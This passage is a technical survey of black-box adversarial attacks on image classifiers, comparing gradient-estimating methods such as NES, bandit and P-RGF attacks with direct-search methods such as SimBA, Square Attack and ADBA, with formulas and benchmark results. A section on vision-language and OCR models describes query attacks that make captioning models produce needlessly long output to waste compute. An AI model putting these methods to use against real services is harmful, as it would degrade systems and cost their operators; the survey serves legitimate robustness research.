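*BlackboxBench* (2023), a large comparison of black-box attacks, offers a simpler explanation for hard cases. Its plots of the decision boundary around easy and hard images show that the hard ones lie far from the boundary. An attack on such an image ends at a large distortion, or takes very many queries, because no adversarial example is nearby.

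Distance can't fully explain the hard cases on CIFAR-10. Whenever RamBoAttack brings a pair below 0.9 where an older attack could not, a closer adversarial example existed and the older attack missed it. This is true of roughly nine in ten of the older attacks' failures at that threshold. Distance could still explain the rest, including the 115 pairs on which RamBoAttack also failed, since nobody has shown that a closer adversarial example exists for them.

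The most recent support for the view that there are many local minima comes from score-based attacks. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) proposes such attacks as test problems for optimisers that search for a global minimum. To show that the problems are difficult enough, Zarzecki and Arabas ran a simple local search on each image with 1,000 random seeds. The search brightens randomly chosen pixels, one at a time, and keeps each change that doesn't worsen the objective, until the classifier makes a mistake. Then it reduces each changed pixel as far as it can while keeping the image misclassified.

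Runs with different seeds ended with different pixels and different objective values, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Zarzecki and Arabas conclude that the problem has many local optima, but their search would end in different places even with a single minimum. In the two-pixel example above, where the changes must add up to 1, one run could stop at 0.3 and 0.7 and another at 0.5 and 0.5, because neither can reduce either pixel's change on its own. The boundary there is flat, and the distance has only one minimum. The spread of their results therefore reflects the limits of changing one pixel at a time as well as any local minima in the objective.

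## The view that a rough gradient suffices and queries are the limit

An attack that ends with a poor result may simply have run out of queries. If the objective is nearly linear over the small changes the attacker may make to the image, any direction that points slightly downhill makes progress. A bad estimate then wastes most of a step, but later steps can make up the loss. Researchers who think this is usually the case try to learn more from each query, and expect most failures to disappear as they succeed.

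### What a rough direction is worth

Suppose the objective $f$ is exactly linear near the image and has gradient $g$. If an estimate has cosine similarity $c$ with the true gradient, a downhill step of length $s$ along it lowers $f$ by

$$s\,c\,\|g\| .$$

For a 299 × 299 image, a gradient estimate from 100 random directions has a cosine of 0.019 with the true gradient, so each step makes 1.9% of the progress of a perfect step of the same length.

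The sideways parts of successive steps are unrelated and mostly cancel. After $T$ steps of length 1, the downhill parts add up to $Tc$ but the sideways parts only to about $\sqrt{T(1-c^2)}$. The whole movement therefore has a cosine of about

$$\frac{Tc}{\sqrt{T^2c^2 + T(1-c^2)}} = \sqrt{\frac{Tq}{Tq+d+1}} ,$$

where the right-hand side uses the earlier formula for $c$ with $q$ directions and $d$ coordinates. This is also the cosine of a single estimate from $Tq$ directions. On a linear objective, ten rough estimates are worth as much as one estimate from ten times as many directions, and only the total matters.

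How closely the estimated gradient must align with the true gradient depends on the distance limit. If an attacker with the true gradient could change the classifier's decision within a tenth of the permitted distance, an estimate with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the true gradient is enough to change it at the full distance.

| Distance needed with the true gradient, as a share of the limit | Cosine needed | Random directions needed in total |
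|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 670 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 2,700 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 89,400 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 1.14 million |

In the upper rows, doubling the distance limit cuts the number of directions to about a quarter. The last row requires a very large number of queries, but an attacker who could make that many would still succeed.

Real objectives curve. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a step lowers $f$ by at least $s\,c\,\|g\| - Ls^2/2$. The best step length is $c\|g\|/L$, and it guarantees progress of

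$$\frac{c^2\|g\|^2}{2L} .$$

Progress now depends on the square of the cosine, $c^2$. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (2021) proves the same dependence for the convergence rate on smooth convex objectives, where every local minimum is global. When $q$ is much smaller than $d$, $c^2$ is about $q/d$, so doubling the number of directions roughly doubles both the progress and the queries per step. The attacker therefore gains about $\|g\|^2/(2Ld)$ per direction, however the query budget is divided.

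The search can still descend into a poor local minimum, so the argument also assumes that such minima are rare within the permitted distance.

### One step with mostly random signs

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, tested how accurate a gradient has to be for an attack to work. They took 1,000 random ImageNet images and changed every pixel value by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a single step. They used the correct sign of the gradient for a randomly chosen 20% of the coordinates and random signs for the rest. More than 60% of the altered images fooled the classifier.

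Half of the random signs are right by chance, so about 60% of all signs were correct and 40% wrong. On a linear loss, the wrong signs cancel two thirds of the progress from the right ones, and the step achieves 20% of what a perfect set of signs would. It should then do about as well as a perfect step of 0.01 per pixel. Most of these images were evidently so close to the decision boundary that a limit of 0.05 left a lot of room for error. (The count also includes any images that random signs alone would have fooled.)

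But getting even 60% of the signs right with random directions takes many queries. If all coordinates of the gradient were equal in size, an attacker would need about 17,200 directions, or 34,400 queries at two per direction, to do so for a 299 × 299 image. The NES attack, which averages slopes along random directions, needed an average of only 1,735 queries when it succeeded in the same paper. An attack that takes many steps can therefore probably succeed with a share of correct signs much closer to 50%.

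### Using what the attacker already knows

Each measured slope gives the attacker one equation in $d$ unknowns. Ilyas and colleagues compare NES with least squares, which picks the shortest gradient consistent with all the measurements. They prove that the two are nearly equivalent when there are far fewer measurements than unknowns, and that least squares is the best choice, in a standard statistical sense, when the gradient could be anything. A higher cosine per query therefore has to come from prior knowledge of what gradients look like (a prior).

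They used two priors. The first is that the gradient changes little from step to step. Successive true gradients along the path of an NES attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and they remained correlated even when a single step was as long as the whole distance an attacker is typically allowed. The second is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. Replacing each square tile of the gradient with its average left a vector fairly well aligned with the original, and tiles of $k \times k$ pixels reduce the number of unknowns by a factor of $k^2$.

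Their attack keeps a running guess $v$ of the gradient and improves it with two queries per round.

1. It draws a random direction $u$ and forms two altered guesses, $v + \delta u$ and $v - \delta u$, where $\delta$ is a small number.
2. It moves the image a short way along each guess and compares the resulting losses.
3. It shifts $v$ towards the guess that misled the classifier more, in proportion to the difference.
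4. It moves the image one step along $v$ and keeps $v$ for the next round.

When the attack uses tiles, $v$ is a small image that it enlarges before each query. The method comes from bandit optimisation, the study of repeated choices in which a player learns only the reward for the option they chose.

The team compared the attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images with at most 10,000 queries per image. The target was Inception-v3, which takes 299 × 299 images. Query counts are averages over successful attacks.

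| Attack | Failures, limit per pixel | Queries | Failures, L2 limit | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandit, similarity over time | 11.6% | 1,781 | 30.4% | 2,690 |
| Bandit, both priors | 4.6% | 1,117 | 15.5% | 1,858 |

These averages understate the savings, because the better attacks also succeed on harder images. On the images where NES succeeded, the attack with both priors needed 703 queries under the per-pixel limit, compared with 1,735 for NES, and 999 under the L2 limit, compared with 2,938.

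The failure rates are good evidence that local minima were not the main cause of failure here. Under the per-pixel limit, at least 10.6% of all images were ones where NES failed and the bandit attack without tiles succeeded, with the same type of access and the same query limit. A local minimum in the loss would probably have stopped both attacks, although the bandit attack's running guess at the gradient can also carry it through a shallow minimum. Under the L2 limit, switching from NES to the bandit attack without tiles lowered the failure rate by only 4 points, and most of the gain came from adding tiles.

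*Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Sahu, Shukla and Kolter, 2020) replaced the tiles with a statistical model of how strongly neighbouring coordinates of the gradient vary together. The model has only three or four parameters, fitted using ten queries on each of ten other images. The attack queries smooth wave patterns instead of random directions, estimates the most likely gradient from the results, and takes a single step of 0.05 per pixel.

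With at most 1,000 queries per image, this attack fooled a ResNet-50 on 92.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 77.5% for the bandit attack and 55.7% for NES. Its successful attacks averaged 84 queries. Parsimonious, which searches over sign patterns, reached 97.3% but averaged 179 queries. One straight step based on slopes measured at the original image could hardly fool so many images if the loss curved sharply within the perturbation limit.

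### Borrowing a gradient from another model

An attacker may have a surrogate, a different classifier whose internals are available. Computing its gradient takes no queries to the target, and the two gradients may partly agree. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, use this in an attack called P-RGF. (They are a different team from the one behind OPT and Sign-OPT.)

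Let $v$ now be the surrogate's gradient, scaled to length 1, and let $\alpha$ be its cosine with the target's gradient. P-RGF tilts every random direction towards $v$:

$$u = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,w ,$$

where $w$ is a random direction of length 1 at right angles to $v$. The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0, which ignores the surrogate, to 1, which uses nothing else. The attack combines the measured slopes as before. Cheng and colleagues derive the weight that minimises the expected error:

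$$\lambda^* = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \le \dfrac{1}{d+2q-2} \\[2ex] 1 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \ge \dfrac{2q-1}{d+2q-2} \\[2ex] \dfrac{(1-\alpha^2)\big(\alpha^2(d+2q-2)-1\big)}{2\alpha^2dq-\alpha^4d(d+2q-2)-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For a 299 × 299 image and 50 directions, the attack gives the surrogate no weight if $\alpha$, the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the true gradient, is below 0.0019, and uses only the surrogate if $\alpha$ is above 0.0192. A surrogate gradient that is 89 degrees from the true one has a cosine of about 0.0175, so it can be a better estimate than 50 random directions, which give a cosine of only 0.0137. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the best weight for the surrogate is about 0.013, and the combined estimate has a cosine of 0.0146.

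The attacker doesn't know $\alpha$ but can estimate it with few queries. One extra query gives the slope along $v$. The squared slope along a random direction of length 1 averages $\|g\|^2/d$, so ten random directions give a usable estimate of the gradient's length. The attack re-estimates this length only every ten steps.

Cheng and colleagues attacked three networks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with up to 10,000 queries each and a ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The table shows success rates and the average number of queries per successful attack.

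| Weight on the surrogate | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7%, 1,309 | 99.8%, 749 | 99.6%, 673 |
| Always 0.5 | 96.5%, 1,119 | 97.8%, 710 | 98.7%, 635 |
| From the formula | 98.1%, 745 | 99.6%, 331 | 99.6%, 265 |

The formula saved 43% of the queries on Inception-v3 and 61% on ResNet-50. The saving may have been larger on ResNet-50 because it is a smaller network from the same family as the surrogate. Adding a version of the tile prior further reduced the number of queries on Inception-v3, to 649. The surrogate was most useful at the start of an attack. As the image changed, its gradient agreed less with the target's, and the formula gave that gradient less weight.

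### Searching in a smaller space

*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) reduces the number of unknowns more drastically. The attack searches over a small array of numbers, which a decoder turns into a change to the full image. The decoder is either a resizing operation or part of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and restore them. On ImageNet, the array had 1.15% as many coordinates as the image. AutoZOOM estimates each gradient from a single random direction until it finds an adversarial example, then uses more directions per estimate to reduce the distortion.

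In targeted attacks on 50 ImageNet images, AutoZOOM with the autoencoder always succeeded and needed an average of 13,525 queries to find its first adversarial example. ZOO succeeded on 76% of the images and needed 2.2 million queries. Both searched a space of the same size, so the gap comes from how they estimate the gradient and take steps. ZOO uses 256 queries for a step that changes 128 coordinates, while AutoZOOM uses two for a step that changes every coordinate.

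AutoZOOM also depended on searching a smaller space, without which it failed on ImageNet even with 200,000 queries. Resizing, which took 14,229 queries, did almost as well as the autoencoder, so most of the benefit seems to come from having fewer unknowns rather than from learning what images look like.

### The price is bias

A restricted search can't use the part of the gradient that lies outside its space. If $A$ is the cosine between the true gradient and its closest match within the space, and the space has $d'$ coordinates, the estimate has a cosine of about

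$$A\,\sqrt{\frac{q}{q+d'+1}} .$$

More directions bring the square root closer to 1 but can't raise the cosine above $A$. The table compares a search over all 268,203 coordinates of a 299 × 299 image with a search over 7,500 tiles.

| Random directions | Whole image | Tiles, $A$ = 0.5 | Tiles, $A$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.019 | 0.057 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.171 | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 0.190 | 0.378 | 0.076 |
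| 100,000 | 0.521 | 0.482 | 0.096 |

With $A$ = 0.5, the tiles help until the attacker can sample tens of thousands of directions per estimate. With $A$ = 0.1, they never help. If $A$ falls to zero during the attack, the search halts even though the loss still slopes downhill in the full space. Within the small space, this is indistinguishable from a local minimum, and more queries along the same tiles won't find a direction that lowers the loss.

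A surrogate causes a similar problem if the attacker trusts it too much. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the weight is fixed at 0.5. The error formula that Cheng and colleagues derive then gives a cosine of 0.0103 for 50 directions and only 0.0104 for infinitely many. The average settles on a direction close to the surrogate's gradient and is a worse estimate than 50 random directions give without a surrogate. In the experiments, the fixed weight of 0.5 reduced the number of queries per successful attack but also lowered the success rate on all three networks.

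The attacker can avoid this second kind of bias. The best estimate from a given set of slopes is the projection of the true gradient onto the span of the directions the attacker has tried, as *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* also states. If the attacker adds the surrogate's gradient to these directions and projects, 50 random directions and $\alpha = 0.01$ give a cosine of about 0.0169, higher than either source alone, and a useless surrogate wastes only one query. The attacker can't correct the bias from a restricted space this way, because it never measures a slope outside that space.

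Carrying information over from step to step has risks too. When Cheng and colleagues ran the bandit attack with both priors on VGG-16, it needed 278 queries per success compared with 1,081 for NES, but it failed on 5.1% of images compared with 1.3%. Tiles can't be the whole explanation, since the bandit attack without tiles failed on 6.0%. The running estimate of the gradient may have been slow to follow changes in the gradient, or the settings may have been poorly suited to this network.

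### Captions and documents

Most of these methods date from 2017 to 2020, but attackers still use their gradient estimators. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) describes an attack that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and can get its gradient information from any of six older methods, including NES, the bandit attack and SignHunter, which searches directly for the gradient's signs. Recent work has also moved from classifiers to models that generate text about an image, where the attacker has to devise a loss.

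*VLMInferSlow* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used NES estimates to make four vision-language models write needlessly long captions, which wastes computing power. The attack has access to the text and the probabilities of the possible next words. On one set of photographs, it lengthened captions by 128% for Flamingo and by 82% on average over the four models. The better of two white-box attacks lengthened them by 122% for Flamingo, but it beat the black-box attack on two other models, with increases of 125% and 72% respectively on one of them.

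The comparison slightly favours the black-box attack because it changed the images more. On Flamingo, its changes had an average L2 size of 10.6, compared with 7.1 and 3.6 for the white-box attacks. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their attack needs more steps, which is a problem when a service limits requests.

The choice of loss mattered a great deal. Caption length changes in whole words, so a small change to the image often doesn't affect the length. With length alone as the loss, the attack lengthened Flamingo's captions by 64%. Adding two probability-based measures, which vary gradually, doubled the effect. A rough gradient was enough here, but only after the team made the objective smoother.

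Document-reading models that return only text are much harder to attack. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, tested DeepSeek-OCR, which converts pictures of pages into text. Their loss was the similarity between the text returned for the altered page and the text returned for the original. In a pilot with at most 181 queries per page, none of the nine pages fell to the 5% similarity that counted as success. Attempts to make the model return chosen text did not change its output at all.

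A shortage of queries could explain the nine failures. The attack uses four directions per estimate, which gives a cosine of about 0.001 for a picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels in three colours. But if the output doesn't change, the problem may be the one described earlier for rounded scores. The test system rounds each pixel to one of 256 levels and compresses the page as a JPEG file, which can erase the trial step. Even when the step survives, the model may return the same text. In either case, more queries with the same step size are unlikely to help. Sun and colleagues warn that the signal can vanish in this way. They had not yet finished their comparisons with random noise, so even the pages that did change are weak evidence that the estimates worked.

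Surrogates may be the stronger option against black-box vision-language models. According to *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026), attacks that follow the gradients of surrogates have the highest success rates against these models. The attacks need hundreds of steps per pair of images, but those steps run on the attacker's own computer and use no queries. The surrogate has to suit the target, though. When Wang and colleagues built images with white-box attacks on other models and tried them on Flamingo, the captions got slightly shorter.

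### Small limits and smallest distortions

The evidence for near-linearity comes mainly from attacks with a small, fixed distance limit, and even there it is mixed. On handwritten digits, Sahu and colleagues compared a single step based on their estimated gradient with one based on the signs of the true gradient, at limits from 0.05 to 0.3 per pixel. With about 75 queries or more, the estimated gradient did better. This can't happen if the loss is exactly linear, because the true signs then give the largest possible increase. The digit classifier's loss must therefore be noticeably nonlinear within these limits. Sahu and colleagues attribute the result to their method's knowledge of other images, but slopes measured over a longer trial step could also predict the effect of a long step better than the exact slope at its start.

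An attack that looks for the smallest distortion faces a curved objective even if the classifier is perfectly linear. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and the current image lies on it, at a distance $z$ along the boundary from the point closest to the original. A step of length $s$ along the boundary, in a direction with cosine $c$ to that point, changes $z^2$ to

$$z^2 - 2scz + s^2 .$$

The best step is $s = cz$, which reduces $z^2$ to $z^2(1-c^2)$. With $c^2$ about $q/d$, the attacker needs about $1.39d$ random directions to halve $z$, even when every step has the ideal length. For a 299 × 299 image, this is about 372,000 directions. If following the true gradient would produce an adversarial example within a tenth of the permitted distance, finding one takes only 2,700 directions. A search for the smallest distortion can therefore look stuck for a very long time even when there are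 no local minima. In a space of 3,072 coordinates, halving $z$ takes only about 4,300 directions, but the closest adversarial point in that space may be farther from the original image.

In the AutoZOOM experiments, one direction per estimate was enough to find an adversarial example on every ImageNet image. But when Tu and colleagues then let the attack reduce the distortion, the final distortion was lower with more directions per estimate, though going beyond four helped little. If noisier estimates only meant more queries, one direction should eventually have reached the same distortion. The likely reason it didn't is that Adam, the optimiser they used, keeps its steps roughly the same size when the useful slope shrinks, so a noisy search keeps moving around the minimum without getting close. Shorter steps would let it settle closer. In the Sign-OPT experiments, the number of directions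 affected the speed but not the final median distortion, which suggests that this limit isn't inevitable.

A nearly linear boundary is least plausible for a label-only attack that starts from an image of a different class. The search has to cross most of the distance between two unrelated images, and the boundary can bend many times along the way. In the hard cases that Vo and colleagues studied, another method often found an adversarial example closer to the original image than the older attacks did. If a ridge separates the two solutions, a larger query budget only helps the older attacks converge more precisely on the worse one.

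## The view that attacks should search without estimating gradients

A gradient-estimating attack uses most of its queries only to measure slopes. An attack that tests candidate images directly could take a step after every query, and any query could produce the adversarial example. This is the main argument for searching without gradients, and it is strongest when an adversarial example is close, because the attacker then doesn't need a very good direction.

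Attacks that search without estimating gradients have beaten gradient-estimating ones in many published comparisons. But they also take longer steps and change images in patterns that work well against image classifiers, so their success doesn't prove that estimation wastes queries.

### One direction at a time

SimBA, from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), has the simplest procedure.

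1. It picks an untried direction, such as one colour of one pixel, from a set of directions at right angles to each other.
2. It moves the image 0.2 along that direction and keeps the change if the correct class becomes less probable.
3. Otherwise it tries a step of 0.2 the opposite way, with the same rule.
4. If neither step helps, it leaves the image as it was and picks another direction.

An update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. Because the directions are perpendicular, $T$ kept changes move the image a distance of exactly $0.2\sqrt T$, so 400 changes move it 4. A second version, SimBA-DCT, uses smooth wave patterns instead of single pixels. In a test on a ResNet-50, one of the two steps lowered the probability for 98% of wave patterns but only 73% of single pixels.

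In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, SimBA succeeded on 98.6% of images with an average of 1,665 queries, the bandit attack on 80.5% with 5,251, and NES on 85.4% with 28,174. The NES result is suspicious because the same attack needed only 20,614 queries in the targeted setting, where it had to make the model predict a chosen class. The untargeted attack should have been easier, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one. Guo and colleagues ran NES with default settings, which probably suited the untargeted task badly.

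The wave patterns have the same drawback as the tiles in the previous section. In targeted attacks they reduced the median number of queries from 7,038 to 4,854, but the success rate fell from 100% to 96.5%.

### Searching among corners

If the loss is linear and no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the best attack changes every pixel by exactly $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, which puts the image at a corner of the allowed region. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) found that white-box attacks also end mostly at corners. Their attack, Parsimonious, searches only corners.

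1. It sets every change to $-\varepsilon$ and divides the image into large blocks. On ImageNet there are 192, with 64 in each colour.
2. It measures how much the loss would rise if it switched each block to $+\varepsilon$.
3. It switches the block with the largest gain. Before each later switch, it measures the leading candidate again, but relies on old measurements for the rest.
4. It checks whether switching any block back would help.
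5. It splits each block into four and repeats the search.

Step 3 saves many queries, but it is reliable only if a block's gain never grows as other blocks switch. Moon and colleagues give a two-pixel example in which the gain does grow. Switching the second pixel raises the loss by 0.57 if the first is still at $-\varepsilon$ and by 1.43 if the first has already switched.

The shortcut works well. With up to 10,000 queries per image and each pixel's change limited to 0.05, Parsimonious fooled Inception-v3 on 98.5% of images, compared with 94.9% for the bandit attack and 80.3% for NES. On the images where NES succeeded, Parsimonious averaged 376 queries, the bandit attack 603 and NES 1,660. Parsimonious also has only one setting to choose, the initial block size. The bandit attack's results varied more with its settings, and a real attacker would have to use queries to tune them.

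SignHunter, from *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019), also works with signs. It starts with any pattern of plus and minus signs and flips all of them, then the first half, the second half, each quarter, and so on. It undoes a flip only if the loss falls. On a linear loss, a full pass finds every sign, but this takes about half a million queries for a 299 × 299 image.

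SignHunter usually succeeds much sooner. It fooled an ordinary digit classifier on every test image with an average of 12 queries. Against an ImageNet network hardened with adversarial examples from other models, it raised the error rate from 26.7% to 40.6% after 20 queries and to 90.8% after 1,000. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly describe their method as estimating the signs of the gradient, so it could count as either gradient estimation or direct search. But each of its trial images uses the full permitted change, so any of them could be the adversarial example.

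### Random squares

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, replace the fixed blocks with squares at random positions.

1. The attack begins by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour at $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$.
2. It picks a square at random. In a 224 × 224 image the first squares are 50 pixels wide, and a fixed schedule shrinks them to 3 pixels over 10,000 queries.
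3. In each colour, it sets the change throughout the square to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random.
4. It keeps the new image if the margin loss is lower.

Under an L2 limit, the attack moves part of the change from one window of the image to another, which keeps the total change at the limit.

The team compared attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with at most 10,000 queries each. The table shows failure rates and average queries per success.

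| Limit and attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 per pixel: bandit | 3.4%, 957 | 1.4%, 727 | 2.0%, 394 |
| 0.05 per pixel: SignHunter | 1.0%, 471 | 0.1%, 129 | 0.3%, 95 |
| 0.05 per pixel: Square Attack | 0.3%, 197 | 0.0%, 73 | 0.0%, 31 |
| L2 of 5: bandit | 9.8%, 1,486 | 6.8%, 939 | 10.2%, 511 |
| L2 of 5: SimBA-DCT | 35.5%, 651 | 12.7%, 582 | 7.9%, 452 |
| L2 of 5: Square Attack | 7.1%, 1,100 | 0.7%, 616 | 0.8%, 377 |

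SimBA-DCT did much worse here than in its original paper. With steps of 0.2, it reaches an L2 distance of 5 after 625 kept changes, and it can't undo an early change that contributed little. Steps of 0.1 would allow 2,500 changes within the same distance but would need more queries.

The bandit attack did better than before, partly because Andriushchenko and colleagues corrected an error in its code. The code had chosen which images to attack without scaling them as the network expected. On VGG-16, the failure rate under the per-pixel limit was 2.0% after the correction, compared with 8.4% in the original paper. The bandit results in the previous section come from the uncorrected code, so they understate the attack's performance.

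The same team designed Square Attack, so its comparison is independent only for the rival methods. *BlackboxBench* covers far more attacks, with 29 query-based methods in a common code base. The score-based attacks that made the best use of queries and distance were MCG, P-RGF, BASES and CG-attack. All four use a surrogate, and P-RGF also estimates gradients. This suggests that outside information matters more than whether an attack estimates gradients, though the surrogate also gives these attacks an advantage Square Attack lacks.

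*BlackboxBench* also found that two newer networks, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, were harder to attack with queries than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. It attributes this to smoother decision boundaries.

### Where the advantage comes from

On a linear loss, taking a step after every query gives no advantage. SimBA keeps helpful steps and reverses harmful ones, so its total movement is a sum of directions weighted +1 or −1. Sign-OPT's estimate is the same kind of sum, so Sign-OPT's formula gives the cosine similarity between SimBA's total movement and the best direction.

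The table shows this for 10,000 queries and a 299 × 299 image, with random directions in every case. The simplest search tries one step per query and keeps it if it helps, which leaves about 5,000 steps. These move the image 71 units in total but only 7.7 units downhill.

| Method | Cosine after 10,000 queries |
|---|---|
| One random step per query, kept if it helps | 0.108 |
| Step one way, then the other if needed | 0.125 |
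| Gradient estimate, two queries per direction | 0.135 |
| Gradient estimate, one query per direction | 0.190 |

The gradient estimates do slightly better because they use the size of each slope as well as its sign. If direct search does better on real classifiers, it must have some other advantage.

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared versions of Square Attack to see which features mattered. They attacked a ResNet-50, changing each pixel by at most 0.05, and every version succeeded on every image. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Arranging the same number of pixels in squares reduced this to 153, and giving each colour a single sign throughout the square reduced it to 73.

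Even the version with scattered pixels needed far fewer queries than the bandit attack's 727, probably because it uses the full permitted change from the first query, while the bandit attack builds up its change over many steps. On VGG-16, the median was one query for Square Attack and 36 for the bandit attack. Square Attack's initial stripes alone therefore fooled the model on at least half of the images.

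The squares may help because the small filters in a convolutional network respond most strongly when the change covers them completely. A 6 × 6 square fully covers a 3 × 3 filter at 16 positions. A 3 × 12 strip has the same area but fully covers the filter at only 10 positions, and scattered pixels rarely cover it at all. Using a single sign helps for the same reason as the tile prior.

*DP-TRAE* (2025) keeps SimBA's loop but changes groups of neighbouring pixels together, because testing pixels one at a time takes too many queries.

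Gradient estimation can use large steps and structured patterns too. The one-step attack by Sahu and colleagues, which estimates a gradient from smooth waves, needed almost as few queries on a ResNet-50 as Square Attack, although it failed more often. Most of the advantage of direct search therefore seems to come from the size and shape of its changes. A test of this should use the same squares in both kinds of attack and include a network such as ViT-B/16, which doesn't depend on small sliding filters.

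### Keeping only improvements is still local search

An attack that accepts only improvements can get trapped like any other local search. On the toy function from the first section, a search that reaches the shallow minimum and never tries a step longer than 1 stays there. A step of 1.5 to the right lands at a lower point in the deeper valley, so a search that tries it accepts it and escapes. Square Attack is most likely to escape this way early on, while its squares are large.

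Attacks that search without estimating gradients have no stronger theoretical guarantees than gradient methods. Moon and colleagues prove that their search, if run to completion, stops where no single switch improves the loss. Switching two blocks together might still improve it, and BlockDescent has a similar weakness. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove only that a simplified version of Square Attack approaches a stationary point, assuming a smooth loss and no distance limit.

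As with the tiles, the choice of proposals can stop a search at a point that is not a local minimum. If the loss decreases only along a fine checkerboard pattern, adding the same value to every pixel in a 2 × 2 block leaves the loss unchanged, because the effects on the light and dark squares cancel.

Steps that are too long have a similar effect. On a bowl-shaped loss, a random step of length $s$ from a distance $D$ lowers the loss only if the cosine of the angle between the step and the direction of the minimum exceeds $s/(2D)$. For a 299 × 299 image and steps of length 0.2, about 15% of random steps lower the loss at a distance of 50, but only about one in nine million do at a distance of 10. The search is then practically stuck, although the true gradient is still far from zero and shorter steps would allow further progress.

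We can't tell from failures alone which of these problems occurred. When Moon and colleagues reduced the limit to 0.01 per pixel, a white-box attack still succeeded on 99.5% of images, but Parsimonious succeeded on only 81.3% within 10,000 queries. So adversarial examples existed for most of the images it missed. On those images, it may have stopped at a local optimum or needed more queries to reach the finer blocks.

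Square Attack provides better evidence that the choice of steps matters. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a digit classifier trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, using attacks with an L2 limit of 2.5. Projected gradient descent, a white-box attack, left the classifier with 36.0% accuracy after 100 random starts, while one run of Square Attack left it with 2.4%. Projected gradient descent used the true gradient, so estimation errors can't explain why it did worse.

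Avoiding gradient estimation did not by itself make an attack stronger, however. The bandit attack, which estimates gradients, left the classifier with 32.4% accuracy, while SimBA left it with 75.8% and SignHunter with 94.9%. SignHunter changes every pixel by the same amount, which under this limit is only 0.09, far below the 0.3 that the classifier was trained to resist. Square Attack, by contrast, can concentrate its changes in a small area.

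### Comparing directions by their labels

With only labels, a direct search needs to find out which of two directions reaches the decision boundary sooner. It could measure both distances by binary search, but Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *ADBA*, avoid this by testing both directions at the same distance. (They are a different team from the one behind *VLMInferSlow*.)

The attack stores a pattern of signs and a distance at which that pattern fools the classifier. It makes two new patterns, one by flipping the signs in one block and the other by flipping the signs in the next block. It tests both at the stored distance. If neither fools the classifier, it discards both, and if only one does, it selects that one. If both do, it tries a shorter distance, and if both fail there, it tries one in between. It keeps adjusting the distance until exactly one pattern succeeds or the remaining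 interval is very small.

Suppose the stored distance is 0.10 and the two new patterns reach the boundary at 0.06 and 0.04. Both succeed at 0.10, but only the second succeeds at 0.05. The attack has found the better pattern with four queries, whereas measuring both distances to within 0.001 would take about 14.

A refined version, ADBA-md, chooses each test distance so that a new pattern is equally likely to reach the boundary before or after it. Two independent patterns then have a one-half chance of falling on opposite sides, the highest possible. If they fall on the same side, the attack repeats the test with the median of that side. On average this takes two rounds of two queries, matching the four queries Wang and colleagues report. They also report higher success rates than four earlier label-only attacks on six ImageNet classifiers.

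The attack sometimes replaces a good pattern with a worse one, even when every label is correct. In the example, it stores 0.05 although the winning pattern reaches the boundary at 0.04, so a later pattern that reaches the boundary at 0.045 can replace the better one. Wang and colleagues tried comparing each winner with the stored pattern, but this doubled the number of queries and hardly improved the result.

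### When noise decides what to keep

Output noise can make an attack accept a harmful change or reject a helpful one. Suppose every reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.001, and the attack measures both the current image and the proposed one.

| True size of the change in loss | Chance of the wrong decision |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 47% |
| 0.001 | 24% |
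| 0.003 | 2% |

The search is as likely to misjudge a harmful change as a helpful one. These errors alone don't make direct search worse than gradient estimation. On a linear loss, if both methods use the same readings and always step one way or the other, a SimBA-style search has about 80% of the gradient estimate's cosine similarity to the true gradient, with or without noise. In practice, direct search often does better because its long steps change the loss more than the tiny trial steps used in most gradient estimates.

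Reusing an old loss reading is the greater danger. Square Attack compares each proposal with the lowest loss it has recorded and doesn't measure the current image again. Suppose the true loss is 0.500 and the attack tries 1,000 changes that have no real effect. By chance, the lowest reading will be about 0.4968, and the attack will store it. A change that really lowers the loss to 0.499 then has only about a 1% chance of acceptance, compared with 76% if the attack took a fresh reading of the current image. Using a second query per proposal to take that reading would largely prevent the attack from stalling this way.

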